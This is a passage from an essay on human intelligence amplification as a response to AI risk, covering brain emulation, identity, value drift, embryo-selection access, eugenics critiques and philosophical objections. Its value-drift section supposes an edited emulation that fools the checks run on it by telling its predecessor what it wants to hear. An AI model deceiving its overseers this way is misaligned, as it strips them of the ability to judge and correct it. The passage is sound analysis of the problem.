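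Benson-Tilsen also worries that partial success could be dangerous. Scientists might learn enough about the brain to build a powerful learning machine, but not enough to reproduce a particular person. Such a machine would be an AGI with some human abilities and perhaps no human kindness, and it could grow far larger than a human brain. Brain research has contributed to AI before, as the networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s borrowed part of their design from research on the visual system.

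The danger seems smaller now than it would have fifteen years ago, when nobody knew whether AI could get far without copying the brain. AI has since done so, and half-finished emulations would probably not bring AGI much closer in an unrestricted race. They would matter more during a long pause on conventional AI, because governments that had restricted large training runs might still allow brain research as medicine, and it could then become a way around the restrictions.

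### Would the person survive?

Anyone considering uploading would want to know whether they would wake up in the computer or die and leave a copy behind. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers says that an accurate emulation would probably be conscious but might not be the same person. If a scan left the original brain unharmed, the original person would still be there, and the emulation would seem to be somebody else. It's hard to see how destroying the original brain would make the emulation the same person.

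Gradual replacement seems to preserve the person. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of someone's brain with circuits that do exactly the same job. The person wakes up, feels normal and is surely still the same person. The surgeons repeat this every month until no biological brain tissue remains. If the person survived each step, they survived the whole process. Chalmers finds this the most reassuring form of uploading, especially if the person stays conscious throughout, though he does not claim to have settled the question.

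The argument's weakness is that small changes can add up. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. Defenders can answer that the circuits preserve everything the brain was doing, so nothing important is removed. That answer is convincing to someone who thinks a person consists of memories, character and a continuous stream of experience, but not to someone who thinks a person is a living animal.

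Susan Schneider, another philosopher, objects specifically to merging in *Artificial You* (2019). Kurzweil and many other transhumanists believe that a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in a different material. Schneider replies that radical enhancement would change the pattern. If someone replaced their memory and reasoning with far more powerful systems, the resulting mind might, by the transhumanists' own theory, no longer be the same person. She also warns that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness, so a person who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for it might lose all experience while appearing well.

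Chalmers's example supports merging less than it first seems to, because his circuits do exactly what the old neurons did and so preserve the person without making them smarter. A merger that let people keep pace with AI would have to change how they think, and keep changing it as AI improved. Schneider's objection gets stronger with every upgrade. Someone could accept a small implant without much worry and still reasonably refuse the series of upgrades needed to compete. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the disappearance of humanity.

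The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological continuity, such as lasting memories and intentions, even if the later person is not strictly the same one. For AI safety, it matters a great deal whether an emulated researcher still cares about the same things, but it may not matter whether the emulation is the original person or a copy.

### Value drift

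Value drift is a gradual change in what a mind cares about as the mind is altered. Everyone's values change somewhat with age and experience, and people often welcome the change later. But ordinary people keep the same basic emotions throughout their lives and have them in common with everyone around them. Brain technology could change those emotions too. Doctors have already seen small examples in patients who receive electrical stimulation deep in the brain for Parkinson's disease. Some become impulsive or manic, and they do not always notice that anything is wrong.

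Benson-Tilsen thinks that emulations are much more exposed to value drift than other forms of amplification, because those modify a normal human brain, while an emulation requires engineers to rebuild everything. The structures beneath the cortex, which strongly influence emotions and desires, are harder to model accurately than the cortex because they contain a greater variety of cells. Engineers would probably fill the gaps by trying different settings and keeping those that seemed to work. If they judged success by how well the emulation solved problems, they could produce a mind that reasons like the original but has lost some of its compassion, and their tests would not reveal the loss.

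Changes made after the emulation started running would add to the problem. Suppose engineers make 100 improvements, each shifting the emulation's values by one unit. If the shifts are random, they will partly cancel out and likely total about 10 units, the square root of 100, but if they all go in the same direction, they will total 100. Competition would tend to push them in the same direction. An employer who can copy any emulation would make more copies of the ones that work longest and complain least, and edit out distractions such as missing their families. People would have little time to notice the shift, since an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand years in one year.

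Emulations would also offer some protection that living brains can't, because engineers could save a copy before every change, test the new version beside the old one, and go back if something went wrong. The old version could also question the new one about its values. Questioning should catch crude mistakes, but it would become less reliable as the new version became smarter, because a mind with altered values might understand what its predecessor wanted to hear. The engineers would then have to judge the goals of a mind more capable than their own, which is the alignment problem again. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that humans come "pre-aligned" would apply to an emulation only if its makers had copied the emotions correctly.

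## Who would be left behind?

Any technology that makes people smarter will reach some people before others, and some may never get it. Critics fear that the rich would buy it first, that their advantage would become hereditary, and that other parents would then have to enhance their children to keep up. Others worry about the power of a small enhanced group, or object that choosing children for their genes revives eugenics. Unfairness would be a serious harm in itself. It could also make a plan for AI safety fail, because a programme that most voters resent is unlikely to last for the decades it needs.

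### Who can get it now

Embryo screening is the only genetic method on sale, and it is expensive. Orchid Health, which predicts only health risks, charges $2,500 per embryo, or $12,500 for the five embryos that a typical IVF cycle yields. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) lists prices of up to $50,000, before the cost of IVF. An IVF cycle costs about $15,000 in the United States, so the total could reach three quarters of a typical household's annual income. Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans with low incomes, does not cover IVF (Live Science, 2026). The screening companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies.

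The need for IVF limits access even more than the price of the test. American clinics produced 100,158 IVF babies in 2024, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), a press release from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine. That is about one birth in 36. The share varies widely by place, and USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* puts it at 7.3 per cent for Washington, DC, in 2022. In Britain it rose from under 1.4 per cent in 2004 to 3.2 per cent in 2024, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the official statistics from the country's fertility regulator. If the share kept growing at the same compound rate, IVF would not account for half of British births until about 2090.

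Parents might choose IVF more often if they thought it would give them a cleverer child. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Asked in general terms, people favoured screening for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Opinion polls may therefore understate how many parents would use such screening if it were offered to them.

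Even so, anything that works only at conception changes a population very slowly. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, according to HealthDay (2026). If every IVF baby for the next 20 years gained 5 IQ points, and IVF kept its present share of births, about 2 million people would benefit, or 0.6 per cent of the population, and the national average would rise by 0.03 points. If every American baby gained 5 points, the average would rise by about one point in 20 years, and the oldest beneficiaries would only just be adults.

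### A hereditary upper class

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver gave the best-known description of where unequal access might lead. In his imagined America of 2350, about a tenth of the population are "GenRich", descended from people who bought improved genes for their children generation after generation. They run business, the media and science, while the "Naturals" do low-paid work. The two classes rarely intermarry, and Silver expected them to end up as separate species. He didn't think governments could prevent this, because parents want advantages for their children and somebody would always sell them.

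The law professor Maxwell Mehlman calls such a class a "genobility". In *Wondergenes* (2003) he argued that it would endanger democracy, which depends on the belief that people are roughly equal and that a talented child from a poor family can rise. He and the physician Jeffrey Botkin had earlier proposed a lottery for access to genetic enhancement. A lottery would stop wealth from deciding who was enhanced, but it would still divide people into the enhanced and the unenhanced.

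A modest advantage would not create a hereditary class by itself. If someone with a genetic advantage of 5 points has children with an unenhanced partner, the children inherit 2.5 points on average, and if they do the same, the grandchildren inherit 1.25. To create a large gap, families would have to select embryos in every generation and marry only into other families that did the same. At 5 points per generation, they would be 30 points ahead by the sixth generation, born about 150 years after the first selected children. Even moderate intermarriage between the classes would prevent a split into two species.

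Strong amplification could create the gap in a single generation. Suppose that 1 per cent of American babies, about 36,000 a year, gained 50 points, raising their average IQ to 150. Half of them, about 18,000, would be above 150, a level that only about 1,600 American babies a year would otherwise reach. The enhanced children would outnumber the others at that level by more than eleven to one, and could dominate any profession that selects for extreme ability. If the same children gained only 5 points, about 33 more of them would reach 150. Silver's fear is therefore far-fetched for the screening that companies sell today, but reasonable for the technology that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

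### Enhancing to keep up

Some advantages are positional, meaning their value depends on how many other people have them. Suppose that universities admitted the top tenth of applicants strictly by IQ. A child with average prospects would have a 10 per cent chance of a place. Embryo selection that added 5 IQ points would raise that chance to about 17 per cent. But if all parents selected embryos, the chance would fall back to 10 per cent, and a child whose parents refused would have a chance of only about 5 per cent. Families would therefore have to keep paying for embryo selection just to preserve their children's original chances.

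In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses start-ups such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus Genomics, told NPR that parents don't want a "superbaby" and just want a better version of themselves. That may be true of most parents, but worrying that their child will fall behind is enough to make them compete. The bioethicist James Tabery worries that parents who paid for a clever child will blame the child if they do badly at school.

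However, intelligence is only partly positional. Extra height helps someone see at a concert only if others don't grow too, but making everyone smarter would produce better doctors and more inventions, which would benefit people even if their own rank stayed the same. The objection is strongest against enhancement as a way to win university places or keep pace with colleagues. It has little force against enhancing researchers to solve alignment, since a solution would be equally useful whatever their rank.

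### When each generation outdates the last

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that enhancement could leave even the enhanced behind. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) calls the competition between successive groups an "enhanced rat race", and *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) applies the idea to gene editing. Sparrow argues that because nobody can yet enhance people genetically, anyone who thinks the subject urgent must expect rapid progress. But if the technology improves every year, children conceived in 2035 will have better genes than those conceived in 2030 and worse genes than those conceived in 2040. Since people can't go back and edit the embryo they grew from, each enhanced child would become obsolete, often before growing up.

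Sparrow admits that he has to speculate about how this would feel. Employers would probably want each group of enhanced people for a few years and then prefer the next, so most people could expect their income and status to decline throughout their lives. People would mostly meet others with worse genes than their own when they were young, and with better genes when they were older. He cites evidence that people mind being inferior more than they enjoy being superior, which suggests that the arrangement would make people less happy overall. Parents would never find a good moment to conceive, because waiting another year would always give the child better genes. Once the child was born, later children would be superior by the parents' own standards.

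Sparrow argues that genetic obsolescence differs from ageing, which happens to everyone in the same way, and from having outdated skills, which people can fix by retraining. Skills also cover only part of a person's life, while genes seem much closer to who someone is. He adds that people whose parents refused enhancement would become obsolete too, even if only a small minority of other families used it.

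The argument depends on rapid progress, as Sparrow accepts. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls this an "empirical speculation" and notes that others have challenged it, including in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, a commentary on Sparrow's paper. The best polygenic scores for intelligence improved enough between 2019 and 2025 to raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 3.7 points to 5.4, or about 0.3 points a year. At that rate, a 40-year-old would be 3 points behind a 30-year-old. That is less than the difference between two tests of the same person, and experience would easily make up for it.

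A breakthrough such as repeated selection in the laboratory might leave children born just before it 50 points behind children born just after. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees with Sparrow that rapid obsolescence is a real and neglected problem. Both say it does not decide the matter by itself, and Sparrow calls it "somewhat quixotic" to reject a technology because it might improve. Treatments for adults would mostly avoid the problem, since people could take the newer version, but they would have to keep paying for upgrades.

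### A small group with a lot of power

Early users of strong amplification would be few and have a lot in common. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that they might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and don't notice one another's faults. They might be overconfident, and other people might trust them too much. If they came to believe they could build AGI safely, they would be unusually good at persuading everyone else to let them try.

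Shared mistakes can defeat careful checks. Suppose five reviewers examine a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a shared blind spot hides the flaw from all of them, the risk is at least 10 per cent, and adding more reviewers like them won't bring it below that. People selected by scientists for the same trait and raised in the same programme would be more likely than most to share a blind spot.

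Outsiders would find it hard to correct the enhanced researchers. Benson-Tilsen points out that societies have learned to notice when ordinary people are lying, confused or overconfident, but may be much worse at judging people far more intelligent than anyone they have met. The well-designed institution that Yudkowsky and Soares propose could separate powers, publish its work and let outsiders veto dangerous steps. But a veto helps only if outsiders know when to use it, and the reason for enhancing the researchers is that nobody else can judge alignment plans reliably.

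Governments might also race each other. In 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had experimented on its soldiers in the hope of enhancing them biologically. He published no evidence, but other governments might still fear falling behind. Benson-Tilsen suggests that if one government were enhancing its people and refusing to share the method, a rival might hurry to build AGI before the enhanced children grew up. He adds that a regime willing to force enhancement on its people might also force them to work on AGI.

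Competition between countries to enhance their children would probably add little to the AI race at present. AI companies and governments already have strong reasons to hurry, and a rival's enhanced children would not be a threat for 20 years. It would matter much more during a long international pause on AI, which is when Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhancement to happen. A country that suspected its rival of secretly raising a generation of enhanced AI researchers would have a good reason to leave the pause agreement. Sharing the enhancement method openly would remove much of that suspicion.

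### Is it eugenics?

Eugenics was a movement to improve the population by influencing who had children. It had supporters in most rich countries in the early twentieth century, among socialists as well as conservatives. Governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people under pressure or by force and restricted immigration by race, and Nazi Germany murdered people it judged unfit.

Transhumanism is directly connected to this history. Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to a guide to these ideologies by Globaia, an educational website. He had already published *Transhumanism* when he took the post. He had attacked Nazi race theory in the 1930s, but he still thought that humanity should improve its genes, and in the 1960s he favoured encouraging couples to use sperm from outstanding men. The businessman Robert Graham tried something similar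 in 1980, when he opened a California sperm bank that at first sought donations from Nobel prizewinners. It produced a little over 200 children before it closed in 1999.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, through transhumanism and six related movements that together form the acronym TESCREAL. In their view, racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain common among people building AGI. They also accuse those people of using the language of safety to avoid accountability while concentrating power.

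There is evidence for part of this. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list an email that made racist claims about intelligence and used a racial slur, for which he apologised in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risk also discussed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he thought the process was too slow to matter. But a movement's origins don't determine whether its present proposals are right. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything about the people it covers, who disagree about a great deal, including AGI. Yudkowsky, whose movement Gebru and Torres include under the label, wants governments to stop frontier AI work altogether. Gebru and Torres themselves want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

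Defenders of embryo screening usually answer the charge of eugenics by separating state coercion from parental choice. Eugenicists wanted governments to decide who should have children, whereas screening lets parents decide about their own. Benson-Tilsen supports parental choice but considers this answer too shallow. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he imagines a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. The policy forces nobody, but it is plainly eugenic and wrong. A popular movement that shamed poor people out of having children would also be wrong, even if the state had no part in it.

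He argues that these cases share one mistake, the belief that society can settle which traits are good and should then make sure that children have them. He would instead let parents decide for each child, because they are closest to that child, and keep the state out except in extreme cases. He compares this to free speech, where some statements are better than others but a ministry still shouldn't decide what people say. He also wants neutral genetic counselling, privacy, laws against genetic discrimination, and rules to stop any company from controlling the technology.

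Disability-rights advocates reply that private choices can have the same result as a policy. After Denmark began offering screening to all pregnant women in 2004, the number of babies born with Down's syndrome fell from 55–65 a year to 31 in 2005, Charlotte Ekelund and colleagues reported in 2008. No law required anyone to end a pregnancy. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that prenatal testing encourages parents to let a single trait stand for a whole future person. As fewer people with a condition are born, those who remain may find it harder to get services, company and respect.

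Benson-Tilsen takes some of this seriously. He thinks deafness is bad for a child but also has something valuable in it, and he quotes a parent who said, "We celebrated when we found out about Molly's deafness". Governments are far from leaving such choices to parents. Since 2008, for example, British law has forbidden clinics to prefer an embryo that will have a serious disability over one that won't, and deaf campaigners objected that this prevented deaf couples from choosing a deaf child. If parents may choose only in the direction society approves of, society is still deciding which traits are good.

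Marketing for embryo screening adds to the pressure. Sadeghi told NPR that his company helps people "have their best babies". Center for Genetics and Society (2025), a newsletter from an American campaign group, accepts that the screening companies would almost certainly reject racial hierarchy. But it argues that they present selection as a good investment for families and the nation, and so repeat the early eugenicists' claim that having "better babies" is a civic duty.

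The argument from AI safety makes this problem worse. Benson-Tilsen warns that large benefits to society tend to make coercion seem justified, because one person's freedom looks small in comparison. No benefit is larger than preventing human extinction. A government that believed smarter children were humanity's best hope would be strongly tempted to pressure parents into having them, and then to pressure the children into alignment research. Supporters can avoid this only by treating the safety benefit as a side effect of choices parents make for their child's sake, and by accepting that many parents will refuse.

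### Could everyone have it?

The most optimistic reply to unequal access is that new technologies get cheaper. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives the example of a mobile phone, which cost $12,000 in today's money in 1982, while a far better one now costs $50. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now. Embryo screening may also get cheaper, since most of the expense of predicting traits is in developing the score, which companies have to do only once.

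IVF has not followed that path. Its American price has barely fallen in 25 years, because it depends on skilled doctors and a month or two of unpleasant treatment. Even with a subsidy, a woman would still have to take hormones and have her eggs surgically extracted. Embryo screening also benefits some groups more than others. According to the same essay, Herasight's figures imply that a family of European descent with five embryos could cut a child's risk of diabetes by 47 per cent, but a family of African descent by only 29 per cent. Even if screening were free, this gap would remain until researchers had better data on non-European populations.

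Governments could pay for IVF, and Israel already offers it free to anyone who wants it. The sociologist James Hughes, who led the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s, made public provision central to what he calls democratic transhumanism. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that enhancement should be safe, voluntary and available to everyone through universal health care. He criticised libertarian transhumanists for trusting the market, and left-wing critics for trying to stop technologies they could have made fairer.

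One cycle of IVF and screening for five embryos would cost about $27,500 at today's prices. Providing that for all 3.6 million American births each year would cost about $100 billion, which is large but not impossible at 2 per cent of the country's health spending. The true figure would be higher because many cycles fail. But even a country with universal health care can leave most IVF patients to pay for themselves. Britain's National Health Service paid for 35 per cent of IVF cycles in 2019 but only 28 per cent in 2024, according to the HFEA. It paid for 54 per cent in Scotland and 25 per cent in England.

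The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that people who never get an enhancement can still gain from it. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he compares cognitive enhancement to literacy, which began as the privilege of a few and became more valuable to each reader as more people learned to read. Someone who enhanced their mind and then invented a vaccine would help millions of unenhanced people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations and that most of the rest goes to consumers. Buchanan therefore expects governments to promote useful enhancements as they promote education, and he has proposed an international institution to spread them to poor countries.

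This reply is strong for medicine and science in general, but an enhanced inventor who built an unaligned superintelligence would spread harm just as widely.

The Center for Genetics and Society wants to prevent inequality by prohibiting genetic changes to future children. It argues that such changes are medically unnecessary and would worsen discrimination, and it sees little plausible "middle ground". But a ban in one country may mainly stop people who can't afford to go elsewhere. British clinics are not allowed to select embryos by predicted IQ, but The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients were using data-protection law to get their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company. A ban would still reduce the number of enhanced children, and so the pressure on other parents to compete. It would do less to prevent a hereditary elite, since the richest families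 would be most able to get round it.

### Does a safety plan have to wait for equality?

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen says there is a strong moral reason to share an effective method of amplifying intelligence with everyone, and a political one, because withholding it would cause justified conflict. Since companies already sell embryo screening to prevent disease, he thinks society is entitled to demand equal access once the expensive early development is over. He also thinks general access is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can then steer the extra intelligence towards people with good intentions. If amplification would reduce the risk from AI even with general access, the argument for it is stronger.

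But a safety plan that relies on a few geniuses doesn't need equality, and equality would make it much more expensive. Suppose solving alignment would take 1,000 enhanced researchers, and one enhanced person in 5,500 chose to work on AI safety, the same proportion as among people with IQs above 145 in the earlier example. The world would need 5.5 million enhanced children, who would cost $550 billion at Benson-Tilsen's very rough price of $100,000 each for repeated selection in the laboratory. A selective programme that persuaded half of its children to become alignment researchers would need only 2,000 children and $200 million.

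The selective programme is cheaper because it assumes that half the children will do what the founders want. The children cannot agree to this before they are created, and they would have every right to choose other work, such as music. Adults who had created them to save the world would find it hard not to pressure them. Benson-Tilsen lists parents who enlist their children in a cause among the dangers of amplification. Enhancing adult volunteers would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to do it.

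General access may be less wasteful than in the first calculation, because children who grew up knowing that AI might kill them could take much more interest in the problem than today's adults do. If one in 100 chose to work on it, 100,000 children would be enough, at a cost of $10 billion. Access would still be far from universal, but a country could choose the families by lottery, as Mehlman and Botkin proposed, instead of by income.

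Speed and fairness conflict mainly in the early years. Doctors would have to start with a few children anyway, to find out whether the method was safe. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think inventors must share a method immediately, so a programme could start small if it published its results, allowed outsiders to inspect it and committed to a date for general access. The early inequality would then be easier to justify, because people left out would benefit from a lower risk of extinction. But a small enhanced group would have the most power in those years, and it might find reasons to postpone the date.

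This justification doesn't apply to the present market. Parents who buy embryo screening today have no obligation to people who can't afford it, and a child they select for intelligence is free to join an AI company as an adult.

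## Are there good reasons to remain human?

Many of the objections so far would disappear if augmentation were safe, arrived in time and reached everyone. Some philosophers and religious leaders would still oppose it because they think it would damage something valuable in human life, such as parents' acceptance of their children, people's standing as equals, or the relationships and pleasures that depend on having roughly human abilities. If they are right, augmentation does harm even when it works, and people who want it as protection from AI must show that the danger is great enough to justify that harm.

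### Children as gifts

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, deliberately sets fairness aside. If height treatments gave rich children an advantage, a government could subsidise them for the poor and tax the families who bought them. He would still ask whether anyone should want a society in which parents feel they must spend a fortune to make healthy children a few inches taller. His argument runs roughly as follows:

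1. Nobody earns their natural talents. Knowing this makes people humbler, slower to blame others for their limitations, and readier to share with the less fortunate.
2. Genetic enhancement would turn talents from a matter of luck into a matter of choice.
3. A society that practised it routinely would therefore lose much of its humility and solidarity, even if the treatments were safe and free.

Parenthood is the central case in this argument, because parents love their children without having chosen their traits. Sandel calls this "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. He accepts medicine, which lets a child's natural abilities flourish, and he thinks parents should help children develop their talents. But he sees little moral difference between genetic enhancement and pushing a child through endless coaching, and he objects to both.

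Sandel uses insurance to explain the link with solidarity. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 will each need treatment costing $50,000. If nobody knows who they are, all 100 have a reason to pay $5,000 into a shared fund. If a genetic test identifies the ten, the other 90 have no selfish reason to stay, and the ten must pay for everything themselves. Sandel fears that successful people who saw their talents as achievements would similarly feel they owed others nothing.

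Transhumanists often reply that nature is a poor guide to what is good. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had called for special respect for human nature as a gift. Bostrom points out that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature includes a capacity for torture and genocide. Buchanan (2011), in *Beyond Humanity?*, also rejects the idea that the natural is always good. This is a good answer to Kass, but Sandel already approves of curing disease and worries mainly about what enhancement would do to people's character.

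Buchanan also denies that a wish for enhancement has to reflect a vice. A person can want to improve one thing without wanting to control everything. Parents who chose among five embryos by predicted IQ would still not control most of what their child was like. Even their control over IQ would be limited if the genetic score explained 12 per cent of the variance. Sandel's fear of mastery applies to a technology that could specify a child precisely, and no such technology exists.

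His claim about solidarity has another weakness. Enhanced children would not choose their genes any more than other children do, so they would have the same reason to think themselves lucky and to share what they earn. The claim is more convincing for adults who enhance themselves.

### The child as an equal

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is concerned more with the child's standing than with parents' attitudes. He believes that people can treat one another as free and equal only if each can see themselves as the author of their own life, as Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* explains. Parents who choose a child's genes act as co-authors of that life before the child exists to accept or reject the plan. Habermas concludes that genetic enhancement would damage the equality between the designer and the person designed.

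In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) makes an exception for therapy, because a doctor can presume that a future patient would consent to avoiding a serious disease. He doubts that anyone can presume consent to an enhancement, since even an excellent memory can be a burden. He also distinguishes genes from upbringing, because children can't argue with their genes or later reject them, as they can with what their parents teach them.

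Sandel himself rejects a similar argument. He points out that nobody chooses their own genes, so a child whose parents left everything to chance is no freer than a designed one. Habermas could answer that genes left to chance don't reflect anyone's intentions. A tall woman may feel differently about her height if she learns that her father chose it because he wanted a basketball player.

Bostrom thinks she would be wrong to conclude that she had less choice in life, since a healthier or more intelligent person usually has more options. He recalls that critics in the 1970s predicted, entirely wrongly, that children would suffer severe psychological damage if they learned they had been conceived by IVF. He adds that if later generations disliked what their ancestors had chosen, they would have the technology to undo it. They could use it to change the genes they pass on, but it would be much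 harder to undo the effects on their own brains, which would have already grown.

Habermas also has trouble limiting his objection to genes. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature*, he accepts the implication that it is also wrong for parents to make very young children practise tennis so intensively that they are prepared for little else. Fenton, in *Liberal Eugenics & Human Nature*, argues that modern medicine has already blurred the line Habermas needs between the natural and the manufactured. Embryo selection fits Habermas's argument especially badly, because parents who select an embryo don't alter anybody. If they had chosen differently, a different child would have been born.

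His objection would be much stronger against a programme that bred researchers to solve alignment. The comparison with IVF is less reassuring there, because the programme's founders would want the child to have a particular career, while IVF parents want a child. A child who learned that a government had picked her genes for that purpose would have good reason to wonder whether her life was her own.

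### Human nature and equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights because they all share some essential human quality. He calls this quality "Factor X" and does not reduce it to a single trait such as reason. If biotechnology changed it in some people but not others, he argues, the basis of equal rights could be destroyed. Enhanced people might then claim more rights than everyone else, or infants and disabled people might lose some of theirs.

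Bostrom replies that Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that giving it to new kinds of people means taking it from others. Western societies gradually extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without anyone else losing it, which suggests that the quantity is not fixed. Bostrom also separates two meanings of dignity. One is the right to basic respect, which everyone has equally, and the other is personal excellence, which people already have to very different degrees. Posthumans might be more excellent than humans without being entitled to more respect.

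Buchanan supports this with a threshold view of moral status, on which anyone who can give and respond to moral reasons is a person. On this view, being better at it doesn't make someone more of a person, just as a brilliant judge has no more human rights than a mediocre one.

But not every moral theory has such a threshold. *The perils of post persons*, by Robert Sparrow, notes that if moral status depends on a being's interests, beings with far greater interests could have higher status. Suppose a single dose of medicine would give a human 50 more years of life or a posthuman 5,000. If we only added up years, we would give it to the posthuman, even if the alternative were to save 99 humans. Buchanan admits this possibility, and Sparrow finds it mysterious why that admission should comfort anyone. Fukuyama's worry therefore remains serious for utilitarians, who add up interests, although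 it gives them no reason to think that posthumans would be bad for the world overall.

### The religious case

In its January 2025 doctrinal note *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican argued that a person's worth comes from God, not from skills or intelligence. It holds that God created each person in his image as a unity of body and soul, and it criticises transhumanists for treating the body as an obstacle instead of an essential part of who someone is. If the Vatican is right about worth, transhumanists who measure people by their abilities misunderstand what makes people valuable.

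Pope Leo XIV followed it with an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the treatment of workers in the industrial age.

Bostrom sets aside the question of whether posthumans would offend God. He thinks dignity depends on what people are and could become, not on where they came from, which a Catholic can't fully accept. But a Catholic could accept the reply that if a person's worth doesn't depend on intelligence, becoming more intelligent can't take it away. The Vatican's argument therefore applies much more clearly to someone who wants to leave the body by uploading, or who looks down on the unenhanced, than to someone who wants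 a better memory.

The Church has further reasons to reject most of the genetic methods. It opposes IVF, and it regards discarding an embryo as a grave wrong whatever the parents are selecting for. Sandel points out that the objection to destroying embryos doesn't apply to every way of choosing a child's traits, because clinics can sort sperm by sex before conception. Similarly, repeated selection among cultured eggs and sperm would destroy few embryos, although the Church would still object to conception in a laboratory. Other believers welcome enhancement. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, for example, see technology as one way people may become more like God.

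### Agar's case against becoming posthuman

The philosopher Nicholas Agar once defended enhancement, and Sandel quoted him in 2004 as a supporter of "liberal eugenics". In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar still accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within the range of the most able humans, but he opposes radical enhancement. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of the book, defines radical enhancement as raising abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings".

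This limit matters for AI safety. A researcher with an IQ of 180 would be extremely rare but not unprecedented, so Agar's argument gives little reason to oppose creating one. Benson-Tilsen's target IQ of about 205 is near the limit. An emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a brain is far beyond it, as is anyone enhanced enough to keep pace with a superintelligence.

His argument about what is good for people has four steps:

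1. What it makes sense for people to want depends on what they value.
2. Much of what people value most, including their closest relationships and their favourite art, depends on having human-level abilities.
3. Nobody has good evidence that radically enhanced beings would still value these things.
4. Most people therefore have good reason, by their own standards, not to become such beings.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, says that becoming a posthuman would be a mistake for him, given what he cares about, even though there is nothing objectively inferior about being one. He says the same about becoming a chimpanzee. His example is Jane Austen's novels, which people love for what they reveal about human beings. A mind vastly more intelligent than Austen's characters might find their misunderstandings as dull as most adults find a toddler's picture book.

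Bostrom has suggested that posthumans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, thinks Agar is right to doubt this, since chimpanzees enjoy eating ants off a stick but few humans take much pleasure in it.

Growing up is an obvious counterexample. A child who loves toys will lose interest in them, but nobody advises children to stay as they are. Agar replies that most children want to grow up. Parents can therefore put the future adult's judgement above the child's, which is why they don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army. An adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman has no similar reason to defer to a posthuman who would consider their marriage worthless.

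This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on what each person wants. Someone who most wants to understand mathematics that no human can follow may have good reason to accept radical enhancement, even if it ruins their enjoyment of Austen. Agar says only that radical enhancement would be irrational for the vast majority of people.

Agar's argument passes the reversal test, in which opponents of higher intelligence must explain why the present level should be special. He can answer that people's values developed around it. Bostrom objects that if our ancestors had been so attached to their nature, we would still be picking lice off each other's backs. Agar can accept this, because modern people who are glad that their ancestors changed are judging by modern values. An ancestral ape might reasonably have preferred its own way of life.

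People may also be unable to judge a very alien future. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could make unlimited copies of itself. If present ethics can't answer such questions, nobody has good grounds for calling that future better or worse. Bronstein reports that Agar takes a precautionary approach to such cases and puts the burden of proof on supporters of radical enhancement, who must show that good outcomes are very probable and not merely possible.

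### Living under a kinder power

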